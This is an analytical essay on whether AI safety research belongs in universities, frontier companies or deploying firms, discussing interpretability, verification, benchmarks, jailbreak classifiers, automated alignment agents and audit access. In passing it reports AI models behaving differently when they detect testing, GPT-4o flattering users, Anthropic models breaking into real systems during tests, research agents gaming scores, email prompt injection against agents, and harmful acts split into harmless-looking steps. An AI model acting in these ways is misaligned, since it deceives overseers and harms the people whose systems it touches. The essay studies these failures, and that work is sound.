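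The last premise, about rising value, rests on the fact that failures do more harm when a system can do more. If a model that drafts emails fails for reasons nobody understands, someone can rewrite the email. According to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and hopes for a test, similar to an MRI scan, that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive before a company releases it.

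Greater capability can also make ordinary testing less informative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frontier models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. When the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. If good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence, methods that look inside a model or limit what it can do become more valuable.

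This premise is strongest for failures that nobody yet knows how to detect, and it doesn't apply to every kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For AI-generated child sexual abuse images, they consider the science comparatively mature and see the slow adoption of standards and safeguards as the obstacle. More theoretical research would therefore do little to protect children from this harm.

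### A worked example

Suppose that a company and a university can each spend a year on either capability research or foundational research. The numbers are invented.

| | Capability results in a year | Foundational results in a year | Capability results given up for each foundational one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 100 | 50 | 100 ÷ 50 = 2 |
| University | 1 | 5 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |

The company is 100 times as productive as the university in capability research and 10 times as productive in foundational research. But the university has the comparative advantage in foundational research, because it gives up only a tenth as many capability results for each foundational result. If the university switches from capability to foundational research, it produces five more foundational results and one fewer capability result. The company can make up the lost capability result by moving a hundredth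 of its year from foundational to capability research, which reduces its foundational output by half a result. Together they then produce 4.5 more foundational results than before and the same number of capability results.

The example also shows that this argument proves little about how much the university contributes. The company could produce five foundational results itself by spending a tenth of its year on them. It would give up ten capability results, but anyone who thinks capability research is already moving too fast would see little loss in that. A government that wanted more foundational work might achieve as much by persuading the company to move a tenth of its staff to it as by funding the whole university.

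The calculation also assumes that a university's result is as useful as a company's. But university researchers may have to work on small models, so that only a fraction *p* of their foundational results apply to frontier models. The university then gives up 1 ÷ (5*p*) capability results for each useful foundational one, which is less than the company's 2 as long as *p* is above 0.1. If *p* is exactly 0.1, neither has an advantage, and if it is lower, the university should spend the year on its single capability result. If the university's results are useless without access to the company's models, and the company refuses access, the case for working on foundations fails.

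Access would help, but it takes up company time. Say that each university result requires help from company staff who could otherwise have produced *c* capability results. The arrangement is better than leaving the work to the company if

(0.2 + *c*) ÷ *p* < 2.

If every result is useful (*p* = 1), *c* must be below 1.8, which means 1.8% of the company's year for each result. If only half are useful, *c* must be below 0.8. Even when the calculation favours cooperation, a company might refuse because its own staff would spend the time while its rivals shared the benefit.

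Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, sees the same difficulty. He says in the NSF announcement of the programme that some research needs both a company's scale and a university's depth, and is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone". AI Forge therefore promises university teams access to frontier-scale compute and models. Its organisers evidently don't believe that universities can do all the important foundational work with their own resources.

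### Two research agendas

The Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is the main US policy document in favour of foundational research. According to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety". The administration had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the plan still includes much of what researchers call safety, under other names. The White House recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control (keeping a system within set limits and correcting it when it strays) and adversarial robustness (working properly under attack). It also proposed a hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for security weaknesses, and asked federal science agencies to develop the science of measuring AI.

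DARPA and its partners built the AI Forge programme on that recommendation. In January 2026 they held a workshop to agree on the research challenges. DARPA names eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies among the participants, but no universities, although universities are supposed to lead the projects. The workshop produced 15 challenges, which the organisers will revise every six months, and a plan for a series of "fast-paced" projects. That pace is a poor fit for universities, whose main advantage is supposed to be patience. It is too early to judge the results, as GovSignals' *About AI Forge* reported 129 participating institutions but no active projects in late August 2026.

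The other agenda is international and uses the word "safety" freely. More than 100 participants from 11 countries helped prepare *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on earlier research agendas from academics, companies and the British AI institute. It divided the subject into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, added a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that these measures don't prevent. Its contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, so agreement on what needs studying extends across rival companies and rival countries. However, the agenda is meant for both public and private research, and it doesn't reserve the foundational parts for universities. Some of its priorities,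 such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are not foundational in the ordinary sense.

### What counts as foundations

Interpretability is the example that advocates mention most. DARPA wants researchers to establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced how a pattern for "Dallas" activated one for "Texas", which led to "Austin". To test whether the model used the Texas pattern, they replaced it with the pattern for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The unsolved problem is to use this kind of knowledge to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

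Learning theory is the mathematics of when a system that did well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. It overlaps with research on robustness, which has produced some exact guarantees. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon analysed a method called randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and lets a neural network vote on what they show. If the noise has strength σ and the winning answer gets at least a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is more than half, then no alteration to the image smaller than

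*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and *R* measures the combined change to all the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, *R* is about 1.16. The researchers have to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error. A comparable guarantee against jailbreaks would be very useful, but an attacker can rewrite a whole request rather than alter it slightly, and nobody knows how to define the set of rewritings that a guarantee should cover.

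Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written specification for every permitted input. Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford did this in 2017 for networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, and each neuron could be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their program had to rule out most of these without examining each one. Frontier models are vastly larger, and it is also harder to specify what they should do. Bengio and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. Engineers can state exactly when a drone should turn left, but nobody has stated exactly what it means for a chatbot not to help a poisoner, and a proof based on a bad specification guarantees the wrong thing. A good research problem is to find properties that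 are narrow enough to prove but still useful to guarantee.

Cryptography could let a company prove things about a model without revealing it. After auditors approve a model, the company could publish a short fingerprint of its weights and attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from a model with that fingerprint. The proof would disclose nothing else about the weights, and customers would know that the company hadn't substituted a cheaper model. For large models, producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so the research problem is to reduce that computation. Privacy research has a similar trade-off. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. When ε is 0.1, the change is at most about 10%. A smaller ε protects people better but usually makes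 the model less accurate, and researchers are still looking for training methods that lose less accuracy.

The software around a model also needs study, particularly for agents, which can run programs and send messages by themselves. Engineers put an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach. Checking every action in advance would be safest but may be too slow. DARPA suggests requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest afterwards or by sampling. An agent, or someone who has hijacked it, might then divide one harmful act into many harmless-looking steps. Specialists in operating systems and computer security are the people to work out how to detect this, and they can do much of the work without a frontier model.

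The science of measurement studies what can be concluded from a test result. If an agent completes 95% of single steps correctly in a test and its errors are independent, it would complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. But errors are rarely independent. An early misunderstanding may make all the later steps fail, or the agent may notice a mistake and fix it, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. According to DARPA, the main difficulty in testing agents is that results from today's fixed benchmarks don't credibly predict real-world performance.

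Neil Lawrence and Jessica Montgomery at Cambridge define foundations more broadly, to include law, social science and the needs of the people who use AI. Ezekiel, writing for the higher-education site Wonkhe, similarly argues that universities have an advantage because they have lawyers, sociologists and philosophers as well as computer scientists. He also cites an AI expert at University College London, who says industry leaders say they don't have time for long-term research.

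Mortgage decisions show why the foundations of safety and security should include law and social science. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to explain these decisions, which prevents them from using models that nobody can interpret. An interpretability researcher might be able to list every internal pattern behind a refusal without helping the applicant understand it. Lawyers have to determine what the law counts as an explanation, and social scientists have to find out whether applicants can use it to spot a mistake. DARPA warns that automatically generated explanations can be fluent but false and lead people to trust a system too much. Researchers need to test on people whether this happens. The drawback of including so much is that "foundations" could come to mean almost anything a university does, so supporters of this broader definition need to say which general question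 about AI failure each project would answer.

### Companies have their own reasons to pay for safety

A developer whose model leaks customers' data or deletes their files will lose business, so companies have a commercial reason to fund safety as well as goodwill. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so every company that sells agents has a reason to improve both. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that need explanations, and tells competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability themselves.

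His remark also shows the limits of the commercial motive. A company that wants a unique advantage from a method has a reason to keep the best version private. It also has more reason to study failures its own customers notice than failures that harm other people. The premise about under-supply should therefore cover only particular kinds of knowledge, such as methods that anyone can copy and findings that would make every company's product look worse.

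Rivals sometimes share the cost of such knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. They think AI companies could do the same with thresholds for unacceptable risk and with some tests, because sharing these gives away little competitive advantage. If companies did this on a large scale, the case for universities to do this work would be weaker. But regulators and crash investigators push the aircraft industry to share what it learns, and AI has few equivalent bodies.

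### Foundational work may arrive too late

Foundational research is slow, and Amodei expected AI to advance quickly. In 2025 he thought that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If they did, reliable diagnosis would come at least three years after them. Research on superposition was also slow, with about eight years between the Princeton paper and the identification of 30 million patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet. The models that a doctoral student starts studying today may be obsolete before the thesis is finished.

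Amodei replies that the race isn't all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find some problems even if a complete scan is years away. He also wants governments to limit chip exports to China, which he argues could give democracies a lead of a year or two and let them use part of it to work on interpretability. That plan depends on a contested policy and on companies being willing to slow down while they are ahead.

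A better reply is that nobody knows the timetable. If progress is slower than the boldest forecasts, neglecting ten-year problems now will prove a mistake. If it is fast, some foundational work will still be ready, because researchers have been developing sandboxes, cryptographic proofs and statistical methods for decades and mostly need to adapt them. Universities can work on both the ten-year problems and these adaptations. But the objection does weaken the idea that academic patience is always a virtue, and a professor who takes the short forecasts seriously should probably put some students on questions that could produce usable results within a year.

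### When safety research mainly raises capability

The objection with the most data behind it is that some research makes models more capable and only looks like safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It examined whether a model's score on a safety benchmark mostly reflects its general capabilities.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models and gave each model a single capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100%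 means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
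| Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous cases | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so TruthfulQA followed general capability more closely than capability tests typically follow one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher score on one of these benchmarks, and announce an advance in safety. The paper calls this "safetywashing". Academics have a similar temptation, since describing capability research as safety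 work may help them win a grant.

The choice of metric can determine whether a study measures a model's calibration or mostly its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If one model is always 50% confident and right half the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone. A researcher can fix this problem with pencil and paper, so it is a fair example of inexpensive foundational work.

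The weaker correlations in the study's table may be due to chance, because with 26 models, two unrelated rankings will show a correlation stronger than about 39%, in either direction, roughly one time in twenty. A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models improve, and that safety researchers could do more good elsewhere, but it doesn't make the property unimportant. The study's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had himself led the creation of ETHICS, so the study was not an attack on other people's work.

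Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory, which reasons from large risks down to research problems, a counterproductive guide to priorities. Later agendas have not gone that far. Bengio and colleagues agree that developers improve on, game and exhaust new benchmarks, but they still treat the supervision of AI by other AI systems as a priority. Ren and colleagues had found that the benchmarks for this kind of work mostly measure capability. The two positions are compatible, because supervision can be necessary even when the tests for it are poor.

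Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which a university group can do cheaply using published scores. For most foundational research, this would not show whether the work also advances capability. Their study left out interpretability and the detection of hidden backdoors because these had no well-established benchmarks, and it didn't examine formal verification or cryptographic proof. Interpretability could well help companies build more capable models, since an engineer who understands why a model fails at arithmetic can use that knowledge to improve it.

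## The case for doing safety research inside frontier companies

The second of the four views holds that safety research belongs inside frontier companies because the people who train a model are best placed to test a remedy and put it into use. For example, an engineer who works out why a model fails at arithmetic can fix the fault only if she can retrain the model, as she can at a frontier developer. Someone can hold this view and still accept that a professor may have the better idea.

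### What insiders can do

Anthropic set out much of the argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human ability, and it thought some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that safety researchers needed frontier models to work on.

Company staff get frontier models first. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, note that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. During that time, outsiders could study the model only if OpenAI invited them. Some future models may never be released. Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal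 use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

Training records are most useful when something has gone wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It traced the flattery partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. A university group could have measured the flattery, but it could not have found that cause without the training records. The episode also counts against OpenAI, which released the update because people who tried it liked it, even though some of its testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off.

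Usage logs show a developer what attackers are trying across its whole customer base. The forum essay *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* argues for spreading safety staff much more widely but accepts that only the developer has this overall view. It also grants that interpretability research needs a model's internals, versions saved during training and a lot of compute, most of which the companies hold. A revised version, *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, adds the qualification that developers do not see some of what customers do with their models through Amazon's cloud service.

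### One method, from paper to product

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that protect a chatbot against jailbreaks, show how these advantages combine. Researchers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of example requests and answers, including some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it is written and can stop it midway.

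Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues published the method in January 2025. They had paid outsiders to attack a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours, and nobody found a single technique that got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run. In tests, a revised version cut the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. In May 2025, less than four months after the paper, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A version that Anthropic researchers described in January 2026 screens every exchange with probes of the model's internal activity, which need little compute, and sends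 only the suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

A university could have invented the method and tested it on an open-weight model, and outsiders did much of the attacking. But only Anthropic could then measure refusals on its customers' traffic, build probes into its commercial model, or decide that the protection was worth the extra compute.

Changing how a model behaves is harder than filtering its conversations. After its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during badly configured tests in 2026, Anthropic looked for the cause in its models and training. It found no single root cause, but it did find that biased reasoning had become less common across successive production models, and it suspects that newer training environments are the reason. It also added tests for the behaviour to its pre-release checks, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.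 Outsiders could not have compared the training of successive models. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, so having the model, the records and the staff in one place did not prevent the failure.

### What company and university researchers expect

Insiders may also have a better sense of what is coming. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that automate AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits. Their employers included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

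The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. The academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, and they were more sceptical that progress would become explosive. Everyone at a frontier company said these scenarios were regularly discussed at work and that their superiors encouraged this, while academics had often given them little thought.

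Participants offered two explanations. The first is that academics see less of what happens inside companies. A former company researcher said people inside had watched objections from two years earlier turn out to be false. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, lends this some support, finding that outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The second is academic culture, which may add to the gap. One participant said an academic who raises such ideas risks being taken for a crackpot.

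The other explanation is that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier developer, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will soon do.

Field and colleagues did not test either explanation, and both could be true. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, ten of them through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If academics are sceptical because they see less, that supports doing safety research inside companies, or showing academics more. But a field made up only of company employees would tend to share the same mistakes if companies attract believers.

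METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives a reason not to take insiders' impressions at face value. METR judged that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the framing was problematic, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

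### When AI agents do the research

Companies are now testing whether AI agents can do some of the safety research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether agents could help this research keep up with models that already help build their successors. In the trial Anthropic published that April, nine agents worked in parallel for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They recovered 97% of a performance gap on the task, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week.

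In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

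The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. If either benchmark shows no progress, the result is zero.

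The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, contributed 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

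Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not call this a direct comparison, because the humans could not see a score and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Any idea that clearly damaged the model's general abilities scored zero, and on three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that score after a first attempt might well have fixed the problem. The check for damage was also coarse, since the agents' winning methods all passed it despite lowering the models' scores for following instructions, by about 10 to 12 points on five of the ten failures.

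Another experiment in the study comes closer to what a company would do in its next training run. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, so the result may overstate its success.

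All of these successes came on problems where the agents had a score to raise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that they may not carry over to open-ended research, where people have to judge the result and may miss an agent's errors. Some agents cheated even on benchmarks. The study flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a luckier score. The study did not report any of the 39 as its best method for a failure.

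### Do cheap agents help small groups?

An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour in API charges, compared with $150 an hour in pay for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 (5 × 48 × $4), plus the GPUs. A university group could afford that, and it could use the same small open-weight models. It wouldn't have to write all the software either, because *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) released the code of an agent that fixes safety failures with little human help.

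A company's larger supply of GPUs matters more when each experiment needs more compute. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take 75 GPU-hours, or about 19 hours on the four GPUs a typical academic can use. But if a failure appears only after an agent has worked for days, and each test occupies all four GPUs for four days, 150 tests would take 600 days. A company with 600 GPUs to spare could run them all at once and finish in four days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that harder failures may need such long runs.

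So cheap agents help small groups where a good benchmark exists and a test takes minutes. Elsewhere they make chips more important, because ideas become plentiful while compute still limits the number of experiments. Companies may also keep their best research agents for themselves. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, interviewees mentioned the trade-off between using scarce compute for a company's own research and using it to serve customers. No outside group could have run the Opus experiment at any price, because it needed an unreleased version of the model.

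Small groups can still decide what the agents should aim at, because building a benchmark often takes more thought than compute. An agent has nothing to work towards if nobody has measured the failure. The August study suggests a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results.

### Competition for chips and staff

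A safety team inside a company has to share chips with the people who build and sell the company's products. In 2023 OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team doing this research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Safety and product teams also compete for staff, since both can use engineers who know how to run large training jobs.

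In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. The starting shares are 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Gan labels the 5% an assumption. The closest real figure in the paper is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. That estimate relies on best-effort labels and leaves out the compute that serves customers.

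Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows with the safety share *s* at a rate proportional to

*y* = ½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning at the starting share needs no compute of its own, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% gives *y* ≈ 1.21, so the company learns about a fifth faster. Quadrupling it to 20% makes learning 50% faster than at the starting share.

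Taking the compute from customers worsens service now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. The delay is limited because the company's stock of chips keeps growing. If the company halves its capability research, it reaches the end of the modelled period after 22.1 months instead of 18. In the main scenario, taking enough compute from customers to raise the safety share to 14.8% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. These probabilities are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also reports results for a starting risk of 25%.

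Where the compute for safety research should come from depends on how the company uses its compute now. Under Gan's other assumptions, capability research is the cheaper source if it uses more than about 64% of the company's compute. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which points to slowing capability research. But that figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. Because Gan assumes that a regulator sets the shares and the company complies, the model can show what more safety research would cost but not whether a company would choose to fund it.

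The companies have a response to the charge that they put products first. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its registration statement for investors that it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. The company also describes its compute there as a single pool it can direct to any use. Managers can therefore give a safety team thousands of chips overnight, but they can also withdraw those chips just as quickly.

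A stronger reply is that safety researchers who feel short of compute at a company would usually have far less elsewhere, including at a university. Five per cent of the compute that xAI probably used to train Grok 4 is about 6,000 times what a university team could get from four H100s in a month. Leike's next job was at another frontier company, Anthropic.

### Harm where models are used

The forum essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, written by someone who works in cybersecurity at a software company, makes a different objection. It describes a "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that safety is finished where the model is made. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent read its email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions. The amount of harm depends on whether the agent can also open the customer database or make payments. The firm decides what access the agent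 has, and the developer may never know.

In older industries, operators do some of the safety work. American regulators told banks in 2011 that they must check the financial models they use, even those built by vendors. Airlines have their own safety staff, and hospitals report side effects that drug trials missed. Under the EU's AI Act, a bank that uses someone else's model to score loan applications must likewise arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. Many users of AI aren't ready for this. In banking, according to figures cited in the essay, 70% of firms use AI agents to some extent, but fewer than 12% consider their governance well defined and properly resourced.

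A developer can reply that it can fix a fault for all its customers at once, and most of them will never employ a safety researcher. That is a good reason to make the model as robust as possible before release, but doing so doesn't help with permissions the customer sets. Some people at the companies accept this. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argued in January 2025 that AI safety will resemble computer security, with defences at every stage, including deployment and monitoring.

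The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. In an earlier version of the essay, the author concedes that supporters of company research never claimed that users need no safety staff, only that one more deep specialist does the most good at a developer. That may be right for someone who studies a model's internals or protects its weights. The essay cites an estimate that only a few dozen people do fundamental work on securing AI infrastructure. The claim is less convincing for someone who studies whether nurses overrule a triage program when they should, because that researcher needs a hospital more than a training cluster, and many universities have a hospital.

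## The case for universities as independent examiners

A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, and it also decides how much of the result to publish. The third view is that universities should act as independent examiners, because a professor doesn't lose a job or shares when a product turns out to be faulty.

### Bagchi's argument

In *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, a two-part Communications of the ACM blog post from 2025, Saurabh Bagchi of Purdue University makes the case for universities as independent examiners of AI security. He begins with companies' advantages in compute, data and pay. By his figures, a research scientist at Google DeepMind starts at about $150,000 a year, while a doctoral student at a top American university gets $25,000 to $35,000.

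He then answers each point. Academics can fine-tune an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, which takes far less compute and data than training one from scratch, and many useful datasets are free. Salaries for AI professors have risen, many professors also work part-time for companies, and new students keep arriving who will accept low pay for a few years in order to learn.

Bagchi's main point, under the heading "No Muzzles Allowed", is that companies often forbid their staff, openly or by implication, to find fault with products that bring in money, whereas academics build their reputations by finding such faults. He thinks AI researchers should ideally work for both a university and a company, except in security, where people affiliated with a company are often not free to discuss its weaknesses.

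His answers on compute and data show that academics can do security research, but not that they can examine the products people use, since a weakness in Llama may not exist in ChatGPT. His answer on pay conflicts with his main point, because the part-time jobs that help keep professors in universities also restrict what they can say. He accepts in Communications of the ACM that getting a fix into real software almost always takes cooperation with the company. The argument about publication is the strongest part of the case and doesn't depend on the other arguments.

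### Who can publish, and what restrains academics

A dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models shows how universities and companies can differ as employers of researchers. In 2020 Google told the employees who had co-written the paper to withdraw it or take their names off it. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, objected and lost her job, though Google said she had resigned. Her co-author Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, kept her name on the paper and published it the next year.

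In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Still, company staff publish more than Bagchi's heading suggests. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and others at Google DeepMind worked with academics to show how to get ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. Employees of one company can examine another company's product. Bagchi mentions Carlini's departure from Google DeepMind in 2025 as an example of the muzzle, but he went to Anthropic, not to a university. Companies also publish faults in their own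 models, but their employees don't have the right to publish when the employer would rather wait.

Academics also face limits on their independence. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. Tenure protects professors from dismissal, but not from lawsuits or closed accounts, and students and postdocs, who don't have tenure, run most of the tests. Researchers who rely on a company for free credits or early access to its next model also have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

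Freedom to publish is worth less if the examiner can't find much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious fault. An evaluator inside the company would find it 70% of the time, but the company allows publication of only half of such findings, so the public would hear about the fault 35% of the time. If the evaluator publishes nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is

(0.2 × 0.65) ÷ (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8) ≈ 14%.

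If an academic with a customer account would find the fault only 20% of the time but always publishes, their silence leaves about a 17% chance that the fault exists. The restricted insider's silence is slightly more reassuring. Silence from an examiner with both the insider's access and the academic's freedom to publish would lower the chance to 7%. These invented numbers illustrate why supporters of this view ask for both.

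### What an examiner can conclude at each level of access

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only ask a model questions will miss too much. The table adapts their categories and adds a last row for records of real use.

| Access | What the examiner gets | What the examiner can conclude | What remains unknown |
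|---|---|---|---|
| Customer ("black-box") | Answers, through the product or an API | That a fault exists, and how often it appears in the examiner's own tests | Whether worse faults exist, and whether the model or a filter around it produced an answer |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | How close the model came to a different answer | Abilities the model doesn't show when asked |
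| Full model ("white-box") | The weights, with freedom to retrain the model | Some hidden abilities, and which internal patterns affect an answer | Which training decision caused the fault |
| Company records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, staff | Why the fault arose, and whether the company followed its own rules | How often the fault hurts people |
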